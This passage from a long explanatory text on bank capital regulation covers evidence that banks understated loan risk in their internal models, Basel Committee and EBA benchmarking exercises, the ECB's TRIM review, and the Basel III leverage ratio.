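This stops working when the models differ mainly about rare disasters. Two models might agree about ordinary years but disagree about how often a tenth of all borrowers default at once. The regulator learns which model was right only after such a disaster, and by then a bank that used the optimistic model to hold little capital is insolvent. Colliard considers several ways around this. The regulator could promise to rescue troubled banks that had reported cautious estimates and refuse to rescue the others. It could require so much capital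 that every bank could pay a fine after a disaster, or it could reward banks for reporting high risk. All of these are hard to imagine in practice, especially a rescue that depends on estimates a bank filed years earlier.

If fines are impossible, the best rule in Colliard's model makes the capital requirement respond less to the bank's estimate of the probability of default. For example, halving the estimate might cut the requirement by 10% instead of 25%. Colliard argues that a leverage ratio can make reporting worse. It constrains the safest banks, because their risk-based requirements are the lowest, and they lend less. Interest rates on loans then rise, so riskier banks, which the ratio doesn't constrain, have more to gain from lending. They report lower risk so that their capital requirements allow the extra loans. He gives the same warning about floors based on the standardised approach.

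The disagreement comes largely from how the models are built. Blum's model has two types of bank and two sizes of loss, and a leverage limit is equivalent to a less sensitive requirement when there are only two types of bank. Colliard's model allows for many types, so the two remedies are no longer equivalent. He shows that a leverage ratio could backfire, but we can't use a theoretical model to measure how much interest rates would rise or how many banks would respond.

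The published version of *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (2019) describes a supervisor that audits banks' risk models to discourage bias. Because audits are expensive, the supervisor also makes capital requirements less sensitive to risk, so banks gain less from biased models. The published version adds that a national supervisor may want different capital ratios from those an international body has set, in which case its best course is to tolerate biased models.

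To tell strategic understatement from error, Colliard's 2015 draft suggests testing whether banks understate risk more when they have more to gain from it. The trading-desk studies used the same kind of test.

### The German register

Germany has unusually good data for testing whether banks understated the risk of their loans. The Deutsche Bundesbank, the German central bank, keeps a register of borrowers that owe a bank at least €1.5 million, and banks report to it every quarter. From 2008 they also had to report their estimate of each borrower's probability of default (PD), the method used to set the capital requirement, the risk weight, the collateral and any losses. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) used these records in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, published in the Journal of Finance in 2022.

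Of the 1,603 German banks in the sample, only 45 adopted the IRB approach, but those banks accounted for about half of the loans. They could not move all their loans to the new method at once. Each bank gave the supervisor a plan that divided its loans into portfolios, usually by business unit, and set out when each would move, within five years. The supervisor then examined the models for one portfolio at a time, generally in the order banks applied. It held back models that performed badly or lacked data, and delayed some good ones because it didn't have enough staff. Once it approved a model, every loan in that portfolio moved permanently, so the bank could not choose which individual loans to move.

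For several years, therefore, the same bank used its own models to calculate capital for some company loans and the standardised approach for others, with a fixed risk weight of 100% on the unsecured part. It estimated a PD for both groups, but a lower PD reduced the current capital requirement only for loans in approved portfolios.

Behn and colleagues followed both groups at these 45 banks from 2008 to 2012. They had 237,985 observations under models and 59,000 under fixed weights, where an observation is one bank's lending to one company in one year. This table compares the PDs that banks reported with the share of borrowers that defaulted during the following year:

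| Year | Fixed weights: predicted | Fixed weights: actual | Models: predicted | Models: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2.65% | 2.57% | 1.53% | 3.05% |
| 2009 | 2.92% | 2.48% | 1.93% | 2.89% |
| 2010 | 2.64% | 1.73% | 1.99% | 2.30% |
| 2011 | 2.39% | 1.88% | 1.74% | 2.51% |
| 2012 | 2.37% | 1.93% | 1.60% | 2.13% |

The banks predicted fewer defaults on loans under their own models than on loans under fixed risk weights, but the loans under models defaulted more often in every year. Over the whole period, the banks' average estimated probability of default for the loans under models was 1.8%, while the actual default rate was 2.6%. For loans under fixed weights, the banks' estimates were about right in 2008 and too high afterwards.

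The approved models were slightly better than the others at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who wouldn't, as one would expect when supervisors approve the best models first. But a model can rank borrowers well and still set all of their PDs too low, and the capital requirement depends on the level of the PDs.

### The same company at two banks

The two groups of loans might still have gone to different kinds of companies. To deal with this, Behn and colleagues looked at companies that borrowed from at least two of the 45 banks, where one bank's loan was already under a model and the other's was not yet. German loan contracts usually provide that a default on one loan counts as a default on all of them, so both banks were estimating the same chance of default.

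For the same company in the same year, banks' estimates of the probability of default (PD) were 22 to 29% lower when the estimate affected the capital requirement. The 22% figure also allows for some banks being more optimistic than others in a given year. If a bank reports a typical PD of 0.38% and that estimate is too low by 22 to 29%, the bank needs 5.19 of capital for every 100 of unsecured lending instead of 5.85 to 6.09.

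This comparison rules out the recession as an explanation, since both banks faced the same one, but it can't show which bank was right, because the company either defaults or doesn't regardless of the estimate. The estimates for waiting loans were too high on average, at 2.6% against actual defaults of 2.2%, so some of the gap may come from caution by banks that might well have wanted to look careful while they waited for approval. The default rates in the table are the evidence that the estimates under models were too low, and the comparison within companies makes it harder to attribute this to the mix of borrowers.

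### Where the estimates were furthest off

If banks were responding to the capital rules, the gap between estimated and actual default rates should be widest where a low estimate reduced required capital by the largest proportion. Under the Basel formula, that is among the safest borrowers. Behn and colleagues sorted the loans covered by banks' models by reported probability of default (PD) and split them into four groups with equal numbers of loans. They then calculated how much capital the banks would have needed for the unsecured part of the loans if they had used actual default rates.

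| Reported PD | Unsecured loans (€ billion) | Capital using reported PDs | Capital using actual defaults | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 580 | 10.8 | 35.1 | 226% |
| 0.1 to 0.4% | 147 | 5.8 | 11.5 | 100% |
| 0.4 to 1.1% | 121 | 8.0 | 11.4 | 42% |
| Above 1.1% | 156 | 21.1 | 22.3 | 6% |
| All | 1,003 | 45.6 | 80.3 | 76% |

In the safest group, the average PD was 0.06%, but 0.53% of borrowers defaulted, nearly nine times the predicted rate. This group accounts for €24.4 billion of the €34.7 billion shortfall.

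Some of this pattern would appear even if banks had estimated every PD honestly. A group chosen for its low PDs will include many borrowers whose PDs were underestimated by chance, so the group will default more often than the banks predicted. But the same effect should make the estimates in the riskiest group too high, and defaults there were still 1.2 times the prediction. The €34.7 billion is probably too large, partly because the calculation replaces PDs, which are supposed to be long-run averages, with default rates from five years that included a severe recession.

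Comparing the PDs that two banks reported for the same company also suggests that banks using models understated risk, and this comparison doesn't rely on default rates. The bank using a model reported a PD about 30% lower than the other bank did for companies with below-average risk, and about 12% lower for riskier companies.

Banks with less capital also had more to gain from reporting low PDs. For the same company in the same year, a bank's PD was about 2% lower for each percentage point its capital ratio was lower. At banks with ratios above 16.7%, the gap between predicted and actual defaults reversed. Banks that earned more of their income from lending than from fees and trading also reported lower PDs, while the larger banks among the 45 reported slightly higher ones. These are comparisons between banks, however, and a bank that is short of capital may also be bad at measuring risk.

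Loans under the advanced version of the IRB approach had lower risk weights than those under the foundation version, but higher losses. But the PD gap was wider under the foundation version in the last three years, perhaps because PD was the only estimate those banks could lower. Behn and colleagues had too few loans to confirm these differences with the controls they used elsewhere.

### Did the banks know?

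Interest rates hint at how risky the banks themselves thought their loans were. The register doesn't include rates, so Behn and colleagues worked them out for 11,759 observations from changes in the amounts owed and the interest payments in companies' accounts. On average, borrowers paid 8.8% on loans under models and 7.9% on loans under fixed weights. If banks charge more for riskier loans, they seem to have charged for risk that they didn't report.

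The same difference appears between loans to the same company, where the loan under a model cost one to two percentage points more. The company is equally likely to default on both loans, so a riskier borrower can't explain the gap. The bank charging more may privately have thought worse of the company than its PD implied, or the loans may have differed in some way that the data don't cover, such as their length. The test had only 1,677 observations. Its result is suggestive, but I don't think it establishes wrongdoing, and Behn and colleagues say they aren't alleging fraud.

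The evidence that banks understated risk is weaker for losses than for defaults. The banks' first write-offs were 0.51% of the loan under models and 0.49% under fixed weights. After later corrections, the loss rate was 0.64 to 0.78 percentage points higher in the portfolios under models. First write-offs are a poor guide to losses because banks often take years to admit the full loss on a bad loan.

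### What the banks did with the savings

Risk weights averaged 49% for loans under models. For loans still waiting to move to models, they would have averaged 59% if the banks had put their reported PDs into the Basel formula. The banks used at least some of the capital saved by lower risk weights to lend more. From the two years before Basel II to the two years after it began, lending by the 45 banks grew about 9% more than lending by banks that stayed on the standardised approach. Within the 45 banks, loans in approved portfolios grew about 8% more than loans in other portfolios.

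Most of the extra lending went to companies with low PDs, which was one purpose of the reform. But these companies' PDs were also the furthest below their actual default rates, so the banks were shifting their lending towards companies that were less safe than they appeared.

The smaller banks lost market share because they couldn't spread the cost of building models over enough loans. The 45 banks paid out 40% of their profits to shareholders during the period, while the others as a group kept all of theirs and raised new capital. The reform also helped some companies get loans they would not otherwise have had, and it may have made capital requirements follow differences in risk more closely than under Basel I. Behn and colleagues did not try to weigh these benefits against the harm from weaker banks.

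### Explanations other than intent

The most natural innocent explanation is the recession, which probably accounts for part of the gap in 2008, when the gap was widest. Banks built their models on data from before the financial crisis. German output then fell until early 2009, so any estimate based on calmer years would have been too low. The recession explains less of the later gap, because the economy recovered from 2009 and the estimates under models were still too low in every year to 2012. The same banks' estimates for waiting loans did not fall short, although those loans went through the same recession.

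Still, five years is a short record for a PD that is meant to hold over a whole economic cycle. All the borrowers went through the same single recession and recovery, so the nearly 240,000 observations amount to far fewer independent tests.

Another explanation is a version of the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder in an auction tends to be the one who overestimated the prize's value. Suppose three banks consider lending to a company with a true PD of 1%, and through honest error they estimate 0.5%, 1% and 1.5%. The bank with the lowest estimate needs the least capital, so it can offer the best terms and wins the business. The register then records a PD of 0.5%. Each bank's model could be right on average across all loan applicants and still underestimate the risk of the companies that end up borrowing from that bank. This would affect loans under models most, because a low PD reduces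 the capital requirement only for those loans.

The results by loan age fit this explanation fairly well. Behn and colleagues compared loans that banks made in the 12 months before Basel II began in January 2007 with loans made in the 12 months after. Among loans under models, actual default rates exceeded predicted rates by 0.8 percentage points more for the newer loans than for the older ones in 2009, and by about 1 point more in 2010. Among loans under fixed weights, they found no significant difference between newer and older loans. The 2010 estimate for fixed-weight loans rules out an effect as large as the one under models, but the 2009 estimate is too imprecise to do so.

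The interest rates fit less well with the explanation that banks won business because they underestimated the risk. Those banks should have charged less than their rivals, but the loans whose capital requirements were set using banks' own models had higher interest rates.

The strongest evidence against crude manipulation comes from loans that moved from fixed risk weights to a bank's own model. Behn and colleagues tracked 7,685 observations of lending relationships that made this move and for which the bank had updated its estimated probability of default (PD) afterwards. If bankers had simply lowered their estimates once lower estimates saved capital, the PDs should have dropped, but they didn't change significantly. The most demanding version of the test estimates a 5% rise, with a margin of error that rules out a fall close to 22%.

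Behn and colleagues argue that a sudden drop in PDs for existing borrowers would have attracted the supervisor's attention, while a low first estimate for a new loan would not. That is possible. Loan officers also contribute judgements about things like the quality of a company's management, so a bank could become less willing to record bad news without anybody changing the model. But it is hard to disprove a claim that banks understate risk only where nobody can see it. I think the evidence is strong that the estimates were too low and that capital rules were part of the reason. The evidence that particular people knew the estimates were too low is much weaker.

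Supervisors could have missed the problem because they examined models one at a time, which gave them far fewer defaults to study than the researchers had, and because they did not see the interest rates. They may also have tolerated low estimates to encourage banks to adopt the new method, much as Colliard's published model would predict. Behn and colleagues doubt this because senior officials later complained publicly about differences between banks' risk weights. But those complaints date from 2013 and 2014, so they are weak evidence of what supervisors were thinking when they approved the models.

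### How the argument changed

Behn and colleagues wrote versions of their paper in 2014, 2016 and 2021 before the journal published it. In the 2014 version, they estimated the gap between predicted and actual defaults at 0.5 to 1 percentage points, which is close to the later figures. But they drew a stronger conclusion than in later versions, that complex regulation had "adversely affected the credit risk of financial institutions" and that loans made under models had higher default and loss rates.

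The later text is instead about whether banks could still absorb shocks, and it makes no claim about whether the reform was good or bad overall. It also discusses explanations such as the winner's curse at greater length. The finding about losses is more qualified, because the difference in first write-offs for the same company is no longer statistically significant once the comparison allows for differences between banks in each year. The main result, that banks reported lower PDs when those PDs determined their capital requirements, is still in the text after eight years of revision.

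### American loans with several lenders

Large American loans shared by a group of banks, called a syndicate, allow a similar comparison. Each bank estimates the borrower's risk separately, and the Federal Reserve collects the results. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared banks within the same syndicate and found that those with less capital reported lower risk. The pattern remained after they controlled for lasting differences between banks, so it can't be explained only by some banks always being both optimistic and short of capital.

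In an earlier version of their paper, from 2014, Plosser and Santos found that banks' PDs for the same borrowers could differ by as much as one percentage point across a whole portfolio. That could raise the Tier 1 capital ratio of a typical loan portfolio by up to 33%, for example from 9% to 12%. These are the largest differences they found, and typical ones were smaller.

Plosser and Santos also found that the estimates of banks with little capital explained borrowers' interest rates less well, which suggests that those banks left out information that lenders were using. This resembles the German finding but avoids the problem of comparing interest rates on different loans.

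The American study has its own weaknesses as evidence about capital rules. The estimates in the 2014 version could have saved banks little or no capital at the time, because American loan models were only beginning to count towards official ratios. Banks may have been preparing for when their estimates would count, or trying to look healthy to their supervisors. Like the German comparison within companies, the study can't show which bank was right.

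The American and German results also differ on which loans were most affected. Plosser and Santos found that the link with capital was stronger for large, risky and opaque borrowers, while in Germany the gap was widest for the companies that looked safest. Incentives can explain either result, because understating risk saves a bank proportionally more capital on safe borrowers, but its estimates are harder to challenge when the borrower is opaque. Since incentives fit both patterns, each is weaker evidence that incentives were the cause.

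Banks can also disagree for good reasons. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, used the same kind of confidential American data to measure how much lenders' PDs for the same loan differed. It linked the disagreement to differences in banks' models and access to private information, and to their incentives. Borrowers paid significantly higher interest when lenders disagreed more for these reasons, even after the researchers allowed for the risk of the borrower and the loan. It would be odd for borrowers to pay more because of differences that served only to reduce banks' capital requirements. A bank that has dealt with a company for twenty years may know something that the others don't, and its low PD may be the most accurate in the syndicate.

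<!-- Note for the editor: Mariathasan and Merrouche (2014), Barakova and Palvia (2014), Cucinelli and others (2018) and contrary work from 2024 to 2026 are missing because the research notes hold no findings from them. The 2016 working paper is mentioned only as existing, for the same reason. -->

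## The same loans, different capital: the Basel Committee's test portfolios and the ECB's inspections

Researchers who compare banks' estimates for the same loan depend on companies that happen to borrow from several banks. Supervisors can instead send a group of banks an identical list of assets and have each bank run its approved models on it. On their own loans, one bank may have an average risk weight of 20% and another 40% because the second lends to riskier customers. When both assess the same list, any gap comes from the models or from the rules that each bank's supervisor applies to them. American regulators had tried this on a small scale in 2004 by asking banks to rate mortgages that the regulators had described.

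By 2012 many analysts and investors doubted that banks' risk-weighted assets were comparable. The Basel Committee's July 2013 report on loans, *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)*, gives average credit risk weights for 67 large banks that range from 11% to 62%. For trading, Hay and Thal Larsen's February 2013 newspaper column, *A slight oversight*, put BNP Paribas's market risk-weighted assets at 10% of its trading assets and UniCredit's at 80%. The two banks held different assets, but outsiders had too little information to tell how much of the gap this explained.

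### Trading desks

The Basel Committee tested trading models first. Its *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013) describes an exercise with fifteen international banks. For one diversified portfolio, the highest capital figure was more than twice the lowest. About a quarter of the variation came from the multipliers that supervisors applied to the models' results. The minimum was three, as in the 1996 rule, but some supervisors had set it as high as 5.5. Supervisors typically didn't disclose the multipliers for individual banks, so an investor could think a bank was risky when its capital figure was high because its supervisor was strict.

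In June 2013, 17 banks from nine countries ran a second and harder test, with 35 portfolios of shares, bonds, currencies, commodities and credit derivatives. By then the capital charge also included a VaR calculated from a period of market stress and a separate model for defaults and downgrades. This table, from the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) report of December that year, gives the capital that the banks would have needed for two combined portfolios:

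| Portfolio and multipliers | Lowest (€ million) | Median (€ million) | Highest (€ million) | Standard deviation as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler positions, actual multipliers | 8.6 | 13.5 | 18.5 | 24% |
| Simpler positions, all multipliers at 3 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 18.5 | 26% |
| All positions, actual multipliers | 6.3 | 15.3 | 19.7 | 26% |
| All positions, all multipliers at 3 | 6.3 | 14.2 | 19.7 | 30% |

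For the full set of positions, one bank needed less than a third as much capital as another. Setting every multiplier to three, the minimum, changed neither bank's result, so the supervisor of the bank with the lowest result was already using the minimum. Supervisors seem to have raised some of the other low results, because the spread was slightly narrower with their multipliers than with equal ones. In the first exercise, by contrast, equal multipliers reduced the spread from 31% to 23%.

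The Committee then recalculated each bank's VaR using the same length of price history, the same conversion to ten days and the same method of choosing the 99% loss. This removed about a third of the variation in VaR. The remaining two-thirds or so came from an earlier step, in which the banks calculated what the positions would have gained or lost on past days.

Banks also differed in how far they let gains in one position offset losses in another. Offsetting reduced the full portfolio's VaR by 60% at the bank that allowed the least and by 87% at the bank that allowed the most. If the separate positions' VaRs added up to 100, the first bank would have a portfolio VaR of 40 and the second 13.

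Ten of the banks ran a further test on complex credit positions, mostly left over from before 2008. The rules set a minimum charge for these positions, in case the model's result was too low. But banks calculated the minimum from their own PD and LGD estimates, and it varied even more from bank to bank than the models' results did.

### Loans to governments, banks and companies

For the loan test, the Committee gave 32 banks from 13 jurisdictions a list of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies. Each bank reported its PD for each listed borrower it did business with. Banks using the advanced IRB approach also reported their LGD, usually for an ordinary unsecured loan.

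The banks mostly agreed on which of two borrowers was riskier but disagreed about how risky they were. Similarly, the approved models in the German loan records ranked borrowers fairly well but set PDs too low. In the Committee's test, the banks' estimates of LGD differed especially widely, which matters because capital rises in proportion to LGD. For many government borrowers, the middle half of the estimates covered a range of 25 to 35 percentage points.

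To separate the two inputs, the Committee replaced every bank's PD for a borrower with the median PD, and then did the same for LGD. The figures are standard deviations of banks' risk weights, measured relative to the median bank:

| Borrowers | Banks' own estimates | Same PD for every bank | Same LGD for every bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 110% | 57% | 31% |
| Banks | 43% | 31% | 24% |
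| Companies | 22% | 16% | 14% |

For all three kinds of borrower, giving every bank the same LGD reduced the differences more than giving every bank the same PD. Large borrowers rarely default, so banks had few records of how much they recovered after a default. Many banks assigned one LGD to almost every borrower of a given kind, which was in effect the foundation version with the bank's own figure.

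Supervisors visited 12 of the banks to find out more. Two had submitted estimates based on data that left out the recent financial crisis, and their supervisors had already told them to rebuild the models. Several outliers had based their estimates for very large companies on records of medium-sized ones. When banks relied on judgement because they lacked data, their estimates varied more in both directions.

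The Committee also estimated how much the differences would change a bank's reported capital ratio. Suppose a bank has capital of 10 and risk-weighted assets of 100, of which 40 come from loans to governments, banks and companies. If its risk weights for these loans are 20% below the median, using the median weights would raise the 40 to 50. Its risk-weighted assets would then be 110 and its capital ratio 9.1% instead of 10%.

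The Committee started every bank at a 10% capital ratio and found that 22 of the 32 would stay within one percentage point of it. The most lenient bank would drop to 7.8% and the most cautious would rise to 11.8%. Only two banks would lose more than a point, so the other eight outliers were more cautious than the median. On this evidence, most large banks were not reporting much more flattering numbers than their peers.

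These results could understate the problem, because they assume that each bank is average in the rest of its business, including mortgages. If banks deviated from the median by as much on all their loans, the effect on capital ratios would be roughly two and a half times as large. The Committee advised caution about this larger estimate, partly because a bank that was lenient in assessing governments was not necessarily lenient in assessing companies.

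### How much of the variation was real

The best-known figure from the July report is that differences in what banks owned explained "up to three quarters" of the variation in their credit risk weights. The rest came from differences in how banks and supervisors measured risk. This figure, which has often reassured people about the models, comes from data on about 100 banks rather than from the test portfolio, where the assets were the same by design.

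The Committee first calculated what each bank's average risk weight would be if it used the industry's average weight for each type of asset, so that banks would differ only in their mix of assets. The correlation between these hypothetical averages and the actual ones was just over 60%, and a second calculation attributed about half of the variation between banks to asset mix. Within each type of asset, the Committee tentatively estimated that real differences in risk and differences in practice mattered about equally. Adding the half from asset mix to the quarter from real differences in risk gives three quarters, which is probably how the Committee arrived at its figure.

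This is a rough estimate, and "up to" makes it an upper limit. A correlation of 60% would normally explain only 36% of the variance. The industry's average weights also come partly from the banks' own models. If every bank underestimated the risk of mortgages, a bank with many mortgages would have a low average risk weight, and the calculation would treat this as a real difference in risk. The Committee acknowledged that it did not know the true level of risk.

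Some of the remaining quarter also had causes other than error or manipulation. Some banks had moved more of their loans to models than others, and some countries still applied a floor based on Basel I. National definitions of default differed too. About half of the jurisdictions let banks wait until household or public-sector borrowers were more than 90 days late, up to 180, before counting them as in default.

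### What a test portfolio cannot show

A bank near the median may still be wrong, since comparing banks doesn't reveal when all of them are too optimistic. The July report similarly cautions that two banks can have identical risk-weighted assets that are both based on faulty estimates.

The method can also make banks less cautious. Once a supervisor publishes a median, a bank with unusually high estimates can cite it as a reason to lower them. The Committee warned against letting any benchmarks become "safe harbour" estimates or lead to a general fall in risk-weighted assets. It also thought some variety was good for financial stability, which was similar to the academics' argument in 2001.

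The banks knew that supervisors were testing them. This probably mattered less in the loan test, because each bank had to give estimates for its actual borrowers, and a supervisor could check them against the estimates the bank used for its official capital. The trading portfolios were invented, so a bank could take more care over them than over its everyday positions. Participation was also voluntary. The Committee excluded models that supervisors had not approved and sent teams to six of the 17 banks, but a visit could not reproduce the trading desk's ordinary working conditions.

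Even if banks answer honestly, a test on a fixed list doesn't show what they do with their models the rest of the time. A bank whose model is too lenient on one kind of bond has a reason to buy more of that bond, but every bank's test portfolio contains the same amount of it. The loan list also covered less than a tenth of the banks' company lending by amount and no mortgages, although Basel II had lowered capital requirements most for mortgages. Each household's mortgage usually belongs to only one bank, so supervisors would have to invent borrowers for a mortgage test, as the Americans did in 2004.

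### Testing every year

In 2013 the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that develops common banking rules, ran its own trading exercise alongside the Basel Committee's. It now tests both trading and loan models every year under Article 78 of the EU's capital requirements directive. The EBA (2025) says the aim is to monitor consistency across all EU institutions authorised to use their own models, so these banks can't opt out of the comparison. Mondaq's *Regulatory monitoring EU version* notes that the EBA expects banks still using the older trading models to join the 2026 exercise.

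Annual testing shows whether banks' estimates are converging. The EBA (2026) published the latest results, from the 2025 exercise, on 18 June. The trading part covered 43 banks, whose VaR figures differed little by historical standards. Their figures for VaR in stressed markets and for losses from defaults and downgrades still varied more. Supervisors considered most of the deviations justified.

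Between 2015 and 2024, banks' PDs became more alike for several types of loan, while differences in LGD fell only slightly. LGD had caused more of the disagreement in the Basel Committee's test, so the annual comparisons seem to have helped least with one of the biggest problems. They also don't add to the small number of defaults that banks can learn from.

The EBA also compares banks' PDs with average default rates over ten years, which gives some evidence of whether the PDs are accurate as well as whether banks agree. Default rates explained only part of the difference in PDs. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the decade included a severe recession.

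Banks' results differ even under the standardised approach, where the regulator sets the method. In the 2025 exercise, the average dispersion for its main trading calculation was 8%. Banks made different choices about how to convert currencies and which sector a company's shares belonged to. The EBA selected seven banks for further review. Some of the variation between banks' own models probably comes from similar choices.

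### The ECB opens the models

A test portfolio can identify an unusual bank, but a supervisor has to examine the bank's model to find out what is wrong with it. The European Central Bank (ECB) took on this job for the euro area's largest banks after becoming their direct supervisor in November 2014. It inherited models that national supervisors had approved under their own readings of the rules.

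In early 2016 the ECB and the national supervisors launched the Targeted Review of Internal Models (TRIM). As Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB project report on TRIM* (2021) explains, they wanted to check whether banks' models complied with the law and gave reliable, comparable results. They also wanted supervisors in different countries to treat models the same way.

Inspectors went into the banks to investigate individual models. The ECB's report, *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021), covers models for household and small-business loans, for loans with few defaults, for trading, and for counterparty credit risk, which is the risk that the other side of a derivative contract fails to pay. Inspectors recorded defects as findings, and the ECB then issued binding measures that gave the bank deadlines for correcting its models.

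The ECB carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks for TRIM, which it called the largest project in the history of its banking supervision. It made more than 5,000 findings, an average of about 25 per investigation. The resulting measures raised risk-weighted assets under the investigated models by 12%, or about €275 billion, over three years. At the 8% minimum, this added about €22 billion to required capital.

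GlobalCapital's *ECB* article on the results puts the fall in banks' core capital ratios, which count mainly shareholders' equity, at 0.71 percentage points. A ratio of 14% would have dropped to about 13.3% without the bank losing any money. Reuters' *ECB finds top euro zone banks underreport risk* (2021) gives low estimates of losses after default as one of the problems. Banks had disagreed most about this same input in the Basel Committee's loan test.

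The ECB concluded that banks held more risk than they had estimated. *For EU banks, there can be no ‘back to normal’*, a comment article on Risk.net, argues that many banks had looked healthier before the pandemic than they were. The direction of the change supports both claims. If the errors had been random, corrections would have lowered some requirements and raised others, with little effect on the total.

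But supervisors don't correct errors symmetrically. A larger margin of conservatism raises risk-weighted assets even if the original estimate later turns out to be right. The 12% therefore measures how far the models fell short of the ECB's requirements, not exactly how far they understated losses. It also doesn't show whether anybody chose low estimates on purpose. It is much smaller than the 76% shortfall in the German study, which covered only company loans and included a severe recession.

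### What the first approval had missed

Each of these banks had already satisfied a supervisor that it met Basel II's long list of conditions, yet TRIM inspectors raised thousands of objections. This was partly because TRIM was stricter than the earlier reviews. It was meant in part to replace different national readings of the rules with a common one, so some findings probably concerned practices that a national supervisor had knowingly accepted. Banks and their borrowers had also changed since the original approvals.

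Some national supervisors may also have tolerated biased risk models, as supervisors do in Colliard's published model. They may, for example, have wanted their country's banks to lend more than international standards allowed. The increase under the ECB fits this explanation, but it would also fit the simpler one that the first supervisors lacked time and staff, as the German one did.

Checking a model properly takes a lot of work. Assuming, as round numbers, that each TRIM investigation occupied five people for three months, the 200 investigations would have taken 250 person-years, not counting follow-up on the findings.

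The review also took more than five years, from early 2016 to the final report in April 2021. Some European banks had used models for loans since 2007, so a defect present since the first approval could have lowered a bank's capital requirement for about a decade before an ECB inspector saw it.

TRIM is still good evidence that supervisors can learn. By investigating 65 banks under common rules, the ECB could compare practices that a national authority with three or four large banks could not have. Management Solutions' *TRIM Project Report*, a consultancy's summary, notes that the review confirmed banks could go on using their models, though the ECB imposed limitations to make sure they had enough capital.

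That decision committed supervisors to checking the models for as long as banks use them. Banks revise their models as data and rules change, and the EBA's 2026 results show an increase in material changes that supervisors had approved. To review each change, supervisors need people who understand the model well enough to refuse approval. The Basel Committee had meanwhile decided to rely less on such people by limiting what banks could put into their models and how far the results could lower their capital requirements.

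## Basel III: the leverage ratio, limits on inputs and the output floor

The Basel Committee tightened the rules in two stages. The package it agreed in 2010 raised the amount of capital banks needed and added a limit that does not depend on risk weights, but it made few changes to the rules for loan models. The package of December 2017 restricted the models. The Committee calls both packages Basel III, although many bankers call the second one Basel IV.

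### More capital on the same risk weights

According to the Basel Committee's short guide *Finalising Basel III* (2017), the 2010 package dealt largely with capital and the 2017 package with risk-weighted assets. Deutsche Bundesbank (2018) likewise lists internal models among the matters the Committee settled only in 2017.

The Committee kept the 8% minimum but let banks meet less of it with debt. It raised the minimum for Tier 1 capital from 4% to 6% and required at least three quarters of that to be common equity, meaning common shares and retained earnings. It also added a 2.5% buffer of common equity, which banks build up in good years and can draw on in bad ones. With the buffer, a bank needs common equity equal to 7% of its risk-weighted assets, Tier 1 capital of 8.5% and total capital of 10.5%. The largest international banks need 1 to 2.5 percentage points more.

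The small bank's models had cut its risk-weighted assets from 62 to 50. When the Committee raised the percentage of risk-weighted assets that only owners' money could meet, that part of the bank's requirement went up from 2 to 3.5. If the bank then got approval for models that cut the 50 to 30, that part would fall back to 2.1, because the bank's own estimates still determined its risk-weighted assets.

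The exception was the leverage ratio, an international version of the American rule. A bank's Tier 1 capital must be at least 3% of its total exposures, which include derivatives and commitments off the balance sheet. For a bank that must also hold Tier 1 capital of 8.5% of risk-weighted assets, the leverage ratio requires more capital only if the average risk weight is below about 35%. Northern Rock's was about 17% after the FSA approved its models. On its mid-2007 figures, the 8.5% rule would have required £1.6 billion and the leverage ratio £3.4 billion.

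### The case for a crude limit

The best-known argument for relying on such a limit is in *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), which the two Bank of England officials presented to central bankers at Jackson Hole. A dog catches a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running so that its angle of gaze to the frisbee stays roughly constant. Haldane and Madouros argued that bank regulators would also do better with simple rules, because they know too little about rare crises to use complicated ones.

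Haldane and Madouros argued that a model with many parameters and little data tends to fit accidents of the past, so it describes old events well but predicts new ones badly. They guessed that a large bank's loan models contained thousands or tens of thousands of parameters. A typical loan model might use 20 to 30 years of data, barely enough to include one crisis. They cited a study in which an elaborate investment strategy needed about 250 years of data to beat dividing the money equally among all the assets.

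They then tested which capital ratio had better predicted failure in the crisis. They took about 100 banks worldwide with assets over $100 billion at the end of 2006, of which 37 later failed or needed government intervention. The risk-weighted ratios of the failed banks and the survivors did not differ significantly. The failed banks' leverage ratios were on average 1.2 percentage points lower, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. In a regression with both ratios, only the leverage ratio helped predict failure.

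Among some 8,500 American banks, most of them small, the risk-weighted ratio by contrast predicted which 442 would fail, and the leverage ratio did not. Haldane and Madouros suggest that risk weights may work better for small banks with simple businesses. Their other possible explanation is that the leverage ratio was a poor guide because American banks already had to meet one, which encouraged them to buy riskier assets.

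To see whether simplicity helped even with small banks, they built a model from five standard indicators of a bank's health and used it to predict failures among banks not used to fit it. When they fitted the model to only 100 banks, it did worse than any one of the indicators alone, and worse than assuming every bank was equally likely to fail. Even when fitted to 1,000 banks, it did worse than a single measure of liquidity.

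De Gregorio (2012), in *Comments on The Dog and the Frisbee*, found the evidence persuasive. However, the ratios date from before the crisis, so the risk weights that failed to predict trouble were mostly the fixed ones of Basel I, which are about as simple as risk weights can be. The test is therefore good evidence against relying on risk-weighted ratios alone, but it provides little evidence about whether a bank's own estimates are worse than the fixed weights set by a regulator.

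### Why the Committee kept the risk weights

The usual objection to the leverage ratio is that a rule without risk weights rewards banks for taking risks. Suppose a bank has 100 of mortgages with an average risk weight of 15%. The 8.5% risk-weighted requirement comes to 1.3, but the 3% leverage ratio requires 3, so the bank must hold 3. It can sell 20 of its mortgages and lend the money to property developers at a risk weight of 100% and an interest rate 4 percentage points higher. Its income rises by 0.8 a year, while its capital requirement stays at 3.

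With both rules in force, the bank can swap about 24 of its mortgages for riskier loans before its average risk weight passes 35%. After that, every further swap requires more capital. The leverage ratio limits how much a bank can gain by understating its risk weights, and the risk-weighted requirement limits how far it can fill its leverage limit with risky loans, though a bank can still do some of both.

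The surcharges for the largest banks upset this balance because they raised the risk-weighted requirement but left the leverage ratio at 3%. For a bank with a 2% surcharge, the leverage ratio would have required more capital than the risk-weighted rules only if the bank's average risk weight was below 29%. In 2017 the Committee therefore added a leverage surcharge half the size of the risk-weighted one. With this addition, the same bank needs capital equal to 4% of total exposures instead of 3%, and the threshold rises to 38%.

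### What banks could no longer model

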